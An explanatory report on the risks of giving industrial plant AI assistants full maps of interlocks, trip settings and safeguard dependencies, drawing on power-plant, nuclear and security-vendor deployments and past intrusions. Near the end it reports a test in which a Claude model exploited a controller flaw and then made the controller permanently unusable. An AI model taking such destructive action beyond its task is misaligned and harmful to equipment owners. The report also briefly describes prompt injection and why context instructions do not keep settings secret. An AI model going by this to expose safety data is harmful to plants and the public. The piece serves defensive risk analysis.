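# Risks of Giving AI Assistants Full Maps of the Safety Systems They Help Protect

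## How safety systems and plant assistants work

A plant assistant is an AI assistant that uses a language model to answer questions about one industrial site, such as why an alarm sounded, what shut a turbine down, or which equipment a failed sensor affects. Fu and Gabriel (2026), in *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants*, report that an engineer can spend hours after a shutdown tracing signals backwards through control diagrams by hand. The two researchers, who work for the turbine maker GE Vernova, built an assistant for this work at two gas power plants.

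To answer well, an assistant needs the site's shutdown logic, its alarm and shutdown settings, and some record of which sensor, valve or power supply each safeguard relies on. Together these make up a safety map, the combined record of a site's interlocks, settings and margins, and of how they depend on one another. The same record would help someone who wanted to do damage. In joint guidance on bringing AI into industrial control, the US and Australian cyber-security agencies CISA and ASD's ACSC list safety information and logic diagrams among data that are "highly valuable to cyber adversaries". A fuller map therefore makes the assistant more useful, but also makes a leak more harmful. How much of the map the assistant should hold, and how a site can limit how far its contents spread, depends on what safety systems do and how an assistant produces its answers.

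### A vessel and its safeguards

IEC 61511, the International Electrotechnical Commission's safety standard for the process industries, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm" (IEC, 2003). In a closed steel vessel where a reaction gives off gas, the hazard is overpressure, which could burst the vessel. The safety margin is the distance between normal operating conditions and the point at which damage or harm begins. If the process normally runs at 10 bar and damage begins at 20 bar, the margin is 10 bar, and all the safeguards have to act between those two pressures.

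An alarm sounds at 12 bar, and the operator should then cut the feed. But people miss or misread alarms. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, uses a working figure of about one in ten for how often an operator fails to take the right action. It allows a figure of one in a hundred at best, and only with exceptional care over alarm design, instructions and training.

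If the pressure reaches 14 bar, sensors signal a dedicated controller, which closes the feed valve without relying on the operator. This automatic protective shutdown is called a trip. The sensors, controller and valve form a safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, logic and actuators whose only task is to bring the process to a safe state. The system may have three sensors and trip when any two detect that the limit has been reached, so that one dead sensor neither prevents a shutdown nor causes a false one. The valve may have a spring that closes it if power or the signal fails. HSE recommends such fail-safe design particularly for actuators, which it describes as frequently the least reliable part of a trip.

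If the pressure still climbs, a relief valve opens at 16 bar and vents the gas. The gas pushes the valve open against a spring, so the valve needs no electricity, software or outside signal.

An interlock is a device or piece of logic that blocks an action or forces a shutdown when conditions are unsafe. On the vessel, one interlock might keep the feed valve closed while the outlet is shut. Plant staff often call trip logic an interlock too, but HSE distinguishes between them. In HSE's usage, an interlock prevents an action that could start a hazard and releases by itself once the condition clears. A trip responds to a hazard that is already developing and should normally stay in force until someone resets it.

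The settings matter as much as the devices. A trip at 14 bar leaves 6 bar for the pressure to keep rising while the sensors respond and the valve closes. With a trip at 19 bar, the valve might close too late, and with one at 10.5 bar, the plant would shut down on ordinary fluctuations. HSE lists adequate margins between normal limits, safe limits and system settings among the factors that affect a protective system's performance. A list of settings therefore also shows how much margin the designers left.

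Other industries have close counterparts. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of a railway control system that can stop a train before it enters a section that is flooded or occupied by another train. In a nuclear plant, interlock circuits can block the movement of control rods, and the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, includes those circuits in its safety reviews.

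### Why the safeguards stand apart

A protection layer is one of several safeguards between a fault and an accident, which designers intend to fail independently. The IEC defines it broadly as "any independent mechanism that reduces risk by control, prevention or mitigation", which covers the size of a vessel, a relief valve, a safety instrumented system and an emergency plan. Independence makes several layers more useful than one. Engineers can estimate the chance that all the layers fail together by multiplying their separate chances of failure, but only if the layers are independent.

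Suppose the vessel's alarm and its trip both rely on one sensor, connected by one narrow tube, and the tube blocks while the pressure is normal. The sensor will keep reporting 10 bar even if the pressure rises, so the alarm stays silent and the trip does not act, although both are in working order. The plant was designed with two layers of protection but effectively has one. The IEC calls this common cause failure. A shared power supply or cable route can also produce it, as can a maintenance crew that makes the same mistake on every device it services. HSE's remedies include physical separation and diverse technology, with different manufacturers or software for systems that must not fail together. The relief valve also helps because it works by a spring, and few faults that disable a computer would also jam it.

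The safety system must also be separate from the ordinary control system, which holds the vessel near 10 bar by adjusting the feed. If the control system freezes with the feed open, it causes the emergency the trip is meant to stop, and a trip running in the same controller would freeze too. HSE tells assessors to count control system failure among the events that start an accident, and to give the control system no credit as a safeguard. Similarly, an older NRC review plan for nuclear plants accepts ordinary control systems only if their failure would not significantly affect the safety systems' ability to work.

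NIST describes the traditional safety instrumented system as physically and logically separate from the rest of the control system, with an air gap (no network connection) between them. Some modern designs integrate the two, which has the advantage of letting the safety system send information to the control system and the people monitoring it. The same link also allows information about the safety system to leave it.

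### The levels of a plant network

All this equipment belongs to the plant's operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. Engineers commonly sort OT and the office systems above it into numbered levels using the Purdue model. The table shows how the version used by CISA and ASD's ACSC applies to the vessel, and lists the uses of AI that the agencies associate with each level.

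| Level | What sits there | On the vessel | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Pressure sensors, feed valve | Source of data for models |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable controllers | Controller that holds 10 bar | Small models that detect anomalies |
| 2: local supervision | Operator displays, supervisory control | Screen on which the alarm appears | Early signs of equipment trouble |
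| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians, which archive measurements | Years of pressure readings | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and company systems | Work orders, planning | Language models and agents, analysis of exported data |

NIST advises firewall rules that let each level communicate only with adjacent levels, so that an office computer at level 4 cannot directly reach a controller at level 1. Some sites go further and install gateways that pass data in only one direction.

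According to the two agencies, language models typically run at levels 4 and 5 and may work on data exported from lower levels. But site policy at Fu and Gabriel's two power plants forbids operational data from leaving, so their assistant runs on a server inside the plant.

OT security also has different priorities from office security. NIST lists the confidentiality and integrity of data as the main concerns of a typical office system. For OT, it puts human safety first, then protection of the process, and it calls any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable. Operators need some safety information quickly when things go wrong, so a site cannot tightly restrict access to all of it. But an organisation focused on keeping the plant running safely may give less thought to who can read that information.

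### From question to answer

Suppose the vessel trips and the shift operator asks the assistant why it tripped and what has to be true before a restart. A language model cannot answer from its training alone, because it was trained on plenty of text about pressure vessels but none about this one. Fu and Gabriel point out that no two plants have identical configurations.

The software around the model has to supply the missing facts. It searches a store of site records and might find the entry for the trip, the logic behind it, the restart procedure and a note from last spring about a sticking sensor. It then places these records in the model's context alongside the question. This process is called retrieval. Some stores hold ordinary documents, which the software searches by wording or meaning. Others hold a graph that links every signal and device to the ones it depends on, and the software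 follows those links.

The context is all the text a model is given to answer from. It includes the retrieved records, standing instructions from whoever runs the assistant, and the earlier messages in the conversation. The model generates its answer from this text piece by piece, usually with some randomness, so the same question can produce differently worded replies. It can also produce a plausible statement that no record supports. CISA and ASD's ACSC cite this unreliability when they advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for OT.

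Anything in a model's context can affect its answer. If retrieval brings in forty records and the reply needs three, the other thirty-seven can still influence what the model writes, and follow-up questions can draw on them as long as they stay in the context. An instruction to keep a setting secret is just more text in the context. The model will often follow it, but the instruction does not block access to the setting. Prompt injection, in which text makes a model follow instructions its operator did not intend, exploits the same weakness.

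Some questions need facts that the first search did not return, such as the pressure two minutes before the trip. The model can request these with a tool call, which names a function and its inputs in a structured format. The surrounding software runs the function, here a query to the historian, and adds the result to the context. The model may then answer or make another call. A system that lets the model choose its own sequence of calls is usually known as an agent. The number of calls can vary widely, from 0 to 31 lookups in a prototype that Fu and Gabriel later replaced. An agent's reach depends on the tools and permissions its builders give it, which may go far beyond what any one question requires.

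### Advising and acting

Some tools only read data, while others can change a setpoint (the value a controller tries to hold), open a valve or start a pump. Fu and Gabriel's assistant can read from the alarm server and the historian but cannot send anything to the control system. This limit is traditional for such software. According to HSE guidance that predates language models, expert systems normally support operators, and using them for direct control is novel.

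Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, describe how an assistant might go further and help a plant to recover from a fault. Their software first builds a prompt, which in slightly simplified notation is

p = Φ(x, f, R(K, x, f), h)

Here x is the state of the plant, f the fault, K the store of plant knowledge and h the feedback from earlier attempts. R is the retrieval step, and Φ assembles everything into text. The model proposes an action, and a validator outside the model accepts or rejects it before any equipment moves. After a rejection, the software adds the reason to h and asks the model again. After a fixed number of rejected attempts, control passes to a conventional safety fallback.

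The validator can be a set of rules or a simulation. If the model proposed reopening the vessel's feed valve, a rule-based check could confirm that the valve exists and that the plant's current state permits reopening it, but could not predict whether the pressure would then rise too fast. A simulation could predict this but would take longer. Either way, Vyas and colleagues keep the model subordinate to the interlocks and the safety instrumented system, and never give it authority to execute an action itself.

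R(K, x, f) is the same retrieval step that an advisory assistant performs, so both kinds of assistant can hold the same information about interlocks and operating limits. They differ only in what happens after the model produces its output. The validator checks whether an action is safe for the plant, but not who else might read the prompt. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge this separate exposure when they warn that cloud-hosted models reveal process information to third parties.

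Read-only access stops an assistant from moving the feed valve, but not from telling the wrong person that the trip acts at 14 bar or which sensors it depends on. The trip and the relief valve could still stop a bad command from bursting the vessel, but no later safeguard can take back a setting once someone has read it. The site also cannot replace the setting as it would a stolen password, because HSE expects a plant to verify the safety of any modification to a protective system, and the 20 bar at which damage begins depends on the steel.

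## What a plant assistant knows about its site

The most detailed public account of a plant assistant's contents is Fu and Gabriel's, published in November 2026. Engineers at two gas power plants use the assistant it describes after trips and when investigating alarms. At one site, the assistant's store covers the whole plant's control logic.

### A plant's control logic as a graph

The controllers at these plants run software built from function blocks. Each block performs one small operation, such as a comparison, a timer or a logical "and", and has named inputs and outputs called pins. Signals carry values from one block's output to the inputs of others, and the controller executes the blocks every few tens of milliseconds. Some outputs are protection signals, and the machine trips when any of them turns true.

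Fu and Gabriel first tried to recover this network from the document engineers normally pass around, a 6,979-page PDF printout. They had an image-reading model list the blocks and connections on each page. This took 3.1 hours on four data-centre processors, and only about half of the connections the model reported were real. Most of the pages were not diagrams, and the model lost any connection that ran from one page to another. The controls engineers then pointed out that their engineering software could export the same structure as a table with one row per pin. A laptop builds the graph for one gas turbine controller from that table in under ten seconds, and the graph for a whole plant in under thirty. Someone with the printout could already follow the logic page by page, but the graph lets them search all of it at once.

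The plant-wide graph has 221,406 nodes and 402,240 links. Nearly all the nodes are blocks (97,005) or signals (120,742), and the rest record which device, program and task each block belongs to. The graph covers seven controllers, including those for the gas turbine, the steam turbine and the boiler that recovers heat from the exhaust. One of the seven is a safety controller, so the graph contains both safety logic and ordinary control logic, even though they run on separate controllers.

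The graph covers a large part of a safety map because it contains the shutdown logic and the dependencies between signals. But Fu and Gabriel do not list trip settings among its contents, and a graph of software will not show that two sensors share a cable route.

### Eight kinds of question

The software assigns each question an engineer asks in ordinary language to one of eight types. Four types look up a block, a signal, what produces a signal, or what uses it. The other four trace causes upstream, trace effects downstream, find a path between two points, or extract one region of the graph. Fixed rules recognise common phrasings, and a language model classifies the rest. The assistant rejects questions that fit no type. If a name matches several blocks, it prompts the engineer to choose one. This matters because in one controller the same block name occurs in more than 150 places.

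Conventional code then runs the query under fixed limits. A trace can extend at most 10 links, keep 8 branches open and return 150 nodes, and a path between two points can have at most 16 links. The result records whether a limit cut it short. The language model then explains the result in prose, but it cannot alter the diagram that the engineer sees alongside the explanation.

The maximum of 150 nodes is less than 0.1% of the plant graph. But the caps are meant to keep the computing load predictable, and Fu and Gabriel mention no limit on how many questions one person may ask.

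The database, the software and the model all run on a single on-site server, and the link to plant data is read-only. The researchers tested with a Qwen 3.5 model with 35 billion parameters, small enough to run on one machine with 128 GB of memory.

### The freer agent it replaced

An earlier prototype gave the model tools for searching the graph, including one that accepted any database query the model wrote. The model chose which tools to call and when to stop. Fu and Gabriel compared the two designs on 40 questions, running each question three times with the same model and graph. Tokens, in the table, are the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

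| Measure | Tool-calling agent | Fixed queries |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correct | 85% | 94% |
| Median response time | 14.2 seconds | 4.8 seconds |
| Time within which 95% of answers arrived | 108.6 seconds | 12.7 seconds |
| Average tokens per question | 24,000 | 1,200 |
| Average database lookups | 9.1 | 2.0 |
| Overlap of retrieved records between runs (1 = identical) | 0.61 | 1.0 |

The agent occasionally answered without searching. When it did search, it could retrieve different parts of the plant's logic for the same question on different runs, so it is harder to predict what a question will bring into the context. The token counts only roughly indicate how much more plant data the agent read, because they also include its planning.

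The timings and lookups are direct measurements. The correctness scores deserve less weight because a language model judged the answers against software-generated references, without independent human review. All 40 questions came from templates and concerned the surroundings of a single alarm, in one vendor's control format. Site policy keeps usage data inside the plants, so Fu and Gabriel cannot say whether operators now respond faster or the plants run more of the time.

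### What an engineer can find out in seconds

The only field case reported is a replay of an October 2025 trip involving a valve that bleeds air from a turbine's compressor. Starting from the protection signal, the assistant returned the logical condition that triggers it, and the trace ended at 34 signals. A separate tool then checked the historian. The command to the valve had fallen from 100 to 40 while its measured position stayed near 97, so the valve had not moved as commanded.

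Tracing that logic by hand can take a senior engineer hours, while the assistant took a median of 4.8 seconds in the tests. These times aren't directly comparable, because the first is for an open-ended investigation and the second is for a template question with capped results, and nobody has timed engineers doing the same job both ways. But the assistant probably still saves a lot of time. With it, an engineer can quickly find out which conditions could trip a machine, or what else depends on a sensor that is due for replacement. If the pressure vessel's alarm and trip shared a sensor, the graph would show one signal feeding both, and an intruder could see this as easily as a safety engineer could.

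### Assistants for security teams

OT security analysts instead need to know which devices are on the network, what software they run and which known flaws remain unpatched. At least two companies that sell OT monitoring now offer assistants for these questions.

Dragos sells an assistant called EmberAI. Analysts can use it to list equipment by network zone, software version or the date it first appeared, find devices affected by a newly announced vulnerability, and get advice on reducing the risk when patching has to wait. Dragos states that it does not train on customers' data or share it with third parties. SecurityWeek's *Dragos Unveils AI for OT Security* reports, citing the company's announcement, that the assistant runs inside a Dragos installation that the customer controls and that the data stays there.

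Nozomi Networks' *Vantage IQ* is part of a cloud platform. It ranks a site's riskiest equipment by lifecycle, exposure and software flaws, identifies the most important vulnerabilities and their patch status, and recommends where to place monitoring sensors to remove blind spots. The chat assistant launched in January 2026 and, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), bases its answers on the customer's own asset, communication, vulnerability and threat data.

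Nozomi advertises this assistant as "trained on your environment". Taken literally, the phrase would mean that the model itself was trained on site data, which is very hard to remove afterwards. A buyer would have to ask whether Nozomi means this, because the phrase could also be a loose description of retrieval, which would fit Techzine's account of an assistant that bases its output on information about a particular site.

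The two companies' assistants hold something close to a ranked list of weak points in the network around the equipment. Neither company describes its assistant as holding trip logic or settings.

### Interlock lists and operating envelopes

Some research systems include the material that the GE Vernova graph lacks. Vyas and colleagues propose a fault-recovery assistant for which engineers would load piping and instrumentation diagrams, interlock lists, operating envelopes and catalogues of known faults into a knowledge graph. A reader who had both the interlock list and the operating envelope, which is the range of conditions within which a plant may run, would learn a good deal about the site's safety margins.

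Vyas and colleagues expect building this graph to be the main burden of deployment. Its structure can be reused across plants, but its contents must be collected anew for each one, and a person must still review whatever software extracts from safety-critical documents. They have released two simulated plants for testing, a mixing module and a stirred-tank reactor, but give no performance figures. Although still a design, the graph is the closest thing to a full safety map in the public literature on assistants.

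A programming assistant needs much of the same knowledge. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) describes one that helps engineers write code for a plant's controllers. At the start of a project, the engineer supplies the list of input and output signals with their addresses, the table of labels, the hardware layout and the programs already running. The software indexes all this in a separate store from the general programming references. The engineer can then ask about an existing program or look for conflicts between interlocks before writing new code.

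The two researchers, from Germany's Fraunhofer institute for industrial automation, tried it on a demonstration machine that sorts metal discs by colour. The signal lists were not enough, so someone had to tell the model where the disc magazines stood, which way the belt ran and in what order the discs reached the sorting arms. At a real plant, much of this kind of knowledge exists only in engineers' heads, and an assistant that needs it gives them a reason to write it down.

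Kersting and Benndorf limit the agent with four levels of access: giving advice, writing code, compiling it, and loading it onto the controller. The engineer has to trigger the compilation and explicitly confirm the loading. Even at the advice level, the agent draws on the plant's records. When asked about blue discs, it replied that the machine had no magazine, sensor or sorting path for them. The levels therefore restrict what the agent can do to the machine but not its access to the plant's records. The researchers have not yet measured how much these records improve its code.

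### Nuclear plants

Nuclear operators have been fairly open about using assistants and less specific about what they load into them. Diablo Canyon in California was the first US plant to install one on site. Its owner, PG&E, announced the deal in late 2024. A PG&E vice president said in The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025) that the plant's staff were spending about 15,000 hours a year searching databases, records and procedures. PG&E wanted to cut searches from hours to seconds, according to Communications of the ACM. A plant supervisor told Oak Ridge National Laboratory that staff wanted to ask about a valve in plain language and get its entire history.

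The software, Neutron, is made by a startup called Atomic Canyon. The Markup reported in April 2025 that Neutron ran on eight Nvidia processors at the plant, without cloud access, so that internal documents would not leave the site. At the time, it searched only public regulatory documents, but the plant's own instructions and reports were due to be added later that year. By August 2026, Atomic Canyon said Neutron connects to a station's licensing basis, procedures, maintenance history and engineering records, in a statement quoted in World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*. The licensing basis is the set of documents that a plant's permission to operate is based on, and it normally includes safety limits.

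That month the company also launched NIVA, an assistant for the whole US industry. It combines models trained on public NRC documents with proprietary material such as operating records and corrective procedures for equipment, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). A troubleshooting tool is in development. Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors, was an early user.

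Southern Nuclear instead had its own employees build agents on Microsoft Copilot. One searches the fleet's operating experience to help teams troubleshoot equipment, and another retrieves safety procedures. *AI at work* (Burkett, 2025) reports more than 850 active Copilot users. The article, written by a communications manager at the company, does not cover where the agents keep their data.

Most of the 94 US reactors have now adopted AI in some form, according to an IEEE Spectrum report excerpted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). The report also says that the Nuclearn and NIVA models "don't go anywhere near power plant operations", but this leaves open which records the models can read. None of these public accounts mentions interlock logic or trip settings, and they are too general to rule out that the models have access to them.

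### Where the knowledge is kept

An assistant's knowledge of its site can be in four places, which differ in how long the knowledge stays there and how easily the site can remove it.

| Place | How long it lasts | Can the site delete it? |
|---|---|---|
| Document index or graph | Until someone rebuilds or removes it | Yes, if it also finds the backups and old versions |
| Context | One answer, or one conversation | It disappears by itself unless the software saves a copy |
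| Stored conversations and logs | As long as the retention rules require | Yes, where the site controls the store, though audit rules may forbid it |
| Model weights after fine-tuning | As long as anyone keeps the model | Not record by record |

An index usually contains its own copies of the passages it searches, so deleting the original document does not remove them. Fu and Gabriel label each graph with a version and rebuild it from a new export whenever the control configuration changes, which keeps the answers current. They do not explain what happens to the old graphs, which would still describe every part of the plant that had not changed.

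The context is the most short-lived of the four, because the model keeps nothing once a conversation ends, but logging can preserve it. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to record the inputs and outputs of AI systems, with timestamps, for audits and for analysing the system's behaviour. Vyas and colleagues would also store the context retrieved for every proposed action, and they call such a record non-negotiable for industrial use. Investigators would certainly need it after an accident. But the log also keeps plant records that would otherwise have disappeared when the conversation ended, and over months it builds up a copy of the parts of the safety map people have asked about.

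Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on chosen material, which adjusts the weights, the numbers that determine the model's output. It leaves no separate copy of each document that an administrator could find and erase. Researchers have developed methods for removing the influence of selected data, but the dependable remedy is to go back to a model that wasn't trained on it. The GE Vernova and Fraunhofer systems both supply plant records through retrieval, and neither team describes fine-tuning on them. Atomic Canyon trained its own models on more than 53 million pages of NRC data that The Markup describes as publicly available, while Neutron connects to a station's own records. A site that keeps its private documents out of training in this way can still delete them.

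A leftover copy matters more the longer its contents stay useful. CISA and ASD's ACSC separate engineering configuration data from ephemeral OT data. Configuration data, which the agencies say has "enduring value", includes network diagrams, asset inventories, operating sequences, logic diagrams and safety-related information. Ephemeral data consists of measurements such as voltages, temperatures, pressures and flow rates. For the pressure vessel, the 14 bar trip setting is configuration data and this morning's reading of 10 bar is ephemeral. Nearly everything in a safety map is configuration data, as are the asset inventories that EmberAI and Vantage IQ work from.

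Measurements need some protection too. The agencies warn that if a site trains a model on them, they may persist in statistical form for longer than they otherwise would. Years of archived readings also show where a process normally runs, which is one end of its safety margin. A single reading soon loses most of its usefulness, but a trip setting in a three-year-old log is still accurate unless the engineers have changed it.

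## Why holding all the safety knowledge in one place can make a breach worse

A plant assistant creates little new information. Most of what it searches already exists in drawings, spreadsheets and controller files around the site, so a leak from the assistant might seem no worse than the same files leaking one at a time. But the harm from a complete safety map can exceed the sum of the harms from its parts. If H(A) is the expected harm when an outsider obtains record A, this aggregation claim is that for some records

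H(A and B together) > H(A) + H(B)

On the pressure vessel, one document might list the sensor behind the 12 bar alarm and another the sensor behind the 14 bar trip. If both safeguards use the same sensor, only someone with both documents can find that out. The extra harm comes from revealing this connection, which neither document records but a graph like Fu and Gabriel's would already show.

Holding safety records together can make a breach worse when the records describe connected parts of one system and the attacker can act on them. Two copies of the same alarm list are no more useful to an attacker than one, and a canteen rota does not make a trip setting more useful. Even a complete map is of little use to someone who cannot reach the plant or its network.

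Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (UK NCSC, 2025) and agencies from six other countries make nearly the same claim in their guidance on documenting OT. They describe a "data aggregation risk", in which combined information lets attackers develop capabilities "that would not be possible using the individual pieces alone". They say attackers use stolen information to understand a target, choose which components to attack, and cause an effect. They give set-point limits as an example of information that helps attackers cause an effect.

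The same agencies advise every operator to build a consolidated record of its site's OT, and warn in the same document that this record is a high-value target. They accept the risk because an organisation without a full view of its own systems cannot protect them well. The case for a safety map is similar, and a site is limited in how far it can divide the map because defenders need to see all of it.

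In their December 2025 guidance on AI, CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that attackers can use centralised operational data to "create a more targeted engineering impact", which presumably means damage planned around a particular process instead of a general outage. The warning is one sentence in a passage about collecting sensor data to train models, and the agencies cite no incident or measurement to support it. It still deserves some weight because the agencies investigate intrusions. If the warning is right about sensor readings, it should apply more strongly to trip logic, which stays accurate for years.

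### Compilation and the mosaic argument

Governments have long applied the same idea to their own secrets. US officials call it classification by compilation. Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, lets them classify a collection of unclassified items if together the items reveal an additional association or relationship. That relationship must meet the ordinary standard for classification, and the separate items must not already reveal it. The vessel's shared sensor is a relationship of this kind.

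Intelligence agencies rely on a looser version, the mosaic theory. *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (Pozen, 2005) traces its history in American law. Pozen defines it as the idea that items of little or no use on their own gain significance when combined, and that the resulting mosaic is "worth more than the sum of its parts". According to Just Security, the theory is most familiar from its use in classifying documents and refusing requests under the Freedom of Information Act. The Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in *CIA v. Sims* (1985) when it let the CIA withhold the names of researchers the agency had funded, partly because foreign intelligence services could identify sources from details that looked harmless.

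Pozen considered the theory "essentially valid" but objected to how agencies used it, especially after the attacks of September 2001. An agency can claim that almost any document might complete a picture for an enemy, and a judge cannot show that it would not. Pozen called such claims unfalsifiable and open to abuse, and wanted courts to examine them more closely. In *The Mosaic Theory*, Jaffer (2010) similarly wrote that the theory is uncontroversial as a fact about information, but that governments usually use it to argue for keeping something secret.

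Courts have disagreed about how far that argument extends. In 2002, two federal appeals courts considered whether the government could close certain deportation hearings to the public on mosaic grounds. The Third Circuit sided with the government, but the Sixth Circuit ruled against it, partly because it saw no limit to what officials could close with the same reasoning. The theory can also restrict the government. Just Security notes that Justices Alito and Sotomayor supported a version of it in opinions on surveillance, where they considered how long the monitoring lasted and how much information it gathered.

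A plant could misuse the argument much as Pozen feared. A security manager could deny the night shift a list of trips because any list might be part of a mosaic, and nobody could prove otherwise. The compilation rule is more useful here because it applies only when combining information reveals a specific relationship. Before a site merges two stores, its engineers can try to name what the merged store would reveal that the separate ones do not. For example, trip logic combined with maintenance records would show which safeguards are out of service this week and what else depends on them. If the engineers can't name anything, the case for keeping the stores apart is weak, though they may have missed something.

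### How protection layers multiply

Relationships between safeguards matter so much because of the way engineers calculate risk. In layer of protection analysis, a standard method in the process industries, they start with how often a dangerous event begins and multiply by the chance that each layer fails when the plant needs it:

f = f₀ × p₁ × p₂ × p₃

f₀ is the yearly frequency of the initiating event, each p is one layer's probability of failure on demand, and f is the yearly frequency of the accident. The figures for the vessel below are invented.

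| Event | Figure |
|---|---|
| Control system fails with the feed open | 0.1 a year |
| Operator does not respond to the alarm | 0.1 |
| Trip fails | 0.1 |
| Relief valve fails | 0.01 |

The product is 0.00001, or a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that the vessel bursts. No single layer is especially reliable, so the low figure comes almost entirely from the assumption that the layers fail independently.

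Now suppose one maintenance crew services both the trip and the relief valve, and there is a 0.01 chance that the crew has made a mistake that leaves both out of order. The last two layers can then fail together through that mistake, or separately as before:

f = 0.1 × 0.1 × [0.01 + 0.99 × (0.1 × 0.01)] ≈ 0.00011

That is about 1.1 in 10,000 a year, eleven times the original figure. The shared cause accounts for roughly nine-tenths of it. A relief valve ten times as reliable would only reduce the total from about 1.10 to 1.01 in 10,000, whereas giving the two jobs to separate crews could remove most of the added risk. Knowing that one crew does both jobs is therefore more useful to a safety engineer than any improvement in the valve. That fact may be in a staffing schedule that nobody has compared with the safety study, which is a good reason to build a safety map.

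None of these numbers apply to someone who intends harm. A failure probability of 0.1 for the trip means it would fail on about one demand in ten, averaged over all the faults it might have and all the moments when the pressure might rise. The calculation estimates the chance that the control system will fail while the trip also happens to be broken. An attacker doesn't have to wait for that coincidence, because they can choose when to act and try again if they fail.

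The chance that two layers fail together is always

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

With independent random faults, the last term is P(B). When one person causes both failures, there is no reason to expect it to equal P(B), because it depends on that person's access, skill and knowledge, which maintenance records don't measure. An analyst can't fix the calculation by raising every p. The relief valve has no network connection, so an intruder working only over the network may be unable to reach it, whatever its failure rate. The formula therefore can't be used to show whether deliberate damage is much more likely than 1 in 100,000 a year or practically impossible.

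If an outsider has read the plant's drawings, an intrusion may well be more likely to succeed, but an accidental failure such as a blocked tube is no more likely to happen.

### What intruders have looked for

In 2017, intruders reached the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and put malware on its controllers. The malware, called Triton or Trisis, was the first publicly known to target such a system. It did not work as intended, and the controllers twice detected a fault and shut the plant down safely. The investigation that followed exposed the intrusion. US prosecutors later charged an employee of a Russian state research institute and alleged that the malware was meant to let the plant run unsafely while appearing normal.

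In the Triton attack, the security company FireEye found that the intruders had been in the target company's networks for almost a year before they reached the workstation used to program the safety system. Dragos pointed out at the time that every safety system is configured differently, so an attacker would need to know the particular process to produce a chosen physical effect. This supports the idea that the need for site knowledge is a barrier. But the attempt failed because of faulty code, and public accounts do not establish how much of the plant's trip logic the intruders understood. Triton is better evidence that some attackers will spend a long time trying to reach a safety system than that the lack of a map stopped them.

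In February 2024, CISA, the NSA, the FBI and other agencies published *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, an advisory on Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government attributes to the Chinese state. The US agencies assess that the group primarily collects information that would help with later physical attacks. In one confirmed compromise, it gathered diagrams and documentation about supervisory control systems, relays and switchgear. Relays often act as trips in a power network, detecting faults and disconnecting equipment.

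The intruders took the documents from a file server, so they did not have to reach the control system. The agencies say only that the group "likely" took the files out of the network, and CISA says the group more often explores a network and keeps its access without removing data. In this one confirmed case, a capable state group collected much the same material that a plant assistant would hold, but a single case does not establish how often this happens.

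More recently, Dragos reported in announcing its *9th Annual OT Cybersecurity Year in Review* (2026) that several groups have moved on from holding access to industrial networks and are studying the processes themselves. One group took alarm data and configuration files. Another, Voltzite, which CISA lists as another name for Volt Typhoon, took similar files and investigated what makes processes stop. A third surveyed internet-connected equipment in the United States between March and July 2025, covering operator displays, motor drives and meters together, as if to map whole control loops. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* adds that Dragos found no evidence of a successful break-in during that survey. It also explains that such maps attract attackers because those who have them "no longer need to guess how a process behaves".

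Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks, so it benefits when operators worry about these groups. Still, its account of Voltzite fits what the US agencies had already found, and alarm files have few obvious uses apart from understanding a plant.

Two attacks from the second quarter of 2026 show how much process knowledge can matter. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) takes both from a Kaspersky review of about forty incidents. At an Israeli food producer, an intruder destroyed the compressors of a refrigeration system, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding it. Malware aimed at Israeli water plants deleted itself because of a programming error, and the part meant to affect the water was unfinished. The article calls knowledge of the machinery "the scarce ingredient" in such attacks. However, some of what the intruder needed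 to know was textbook refrigeration engineering, and the incident doesn't show that anyone had stolen the site's records.

Intruders can also do serious damage while knowing very little about a plant. In the summer of 2026, suspected Iran-linked hackers targeted drinking-water and wastewater utilities in 12 US states, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Some operators temporarily could not monitor their systems, and some utilities briefly suspended water service or dealt with sewage floods. Dragos counted more than 3,000 industrial organisations affected by ransomware in 2025, and every industrial ransomware case its responders handled involved significant disruption. A safety map would have added little to attacks like these. It is most useful to an attacker who wants to cause a particular kind of physical damage that the plant's safeguards would normally prevent.

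### When AI supplies the general expertise

Until recently, an intruder who wanted to cause that kind of damage needed both the site's records and an engineer who could interpret them. AI models can now do some of the engineer's work.

In early September 2026, the security company Forescout published a test on programmable controllers, the small computers that run industrial equipment. Its researchers asked Claude models to take a known flaw in one controller and exploit it on a related one. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded after about eight hours, with the researchers steering it away from dead ends, and then made the controller permanently unusable while trying to improve the result. The final stage alone cost more than $500. In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT*, Forescout concluded that the difficulty, cost and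 expertise required would make easier attacks more attractive for now, though TechRadar observes that $500 would not deter a state.

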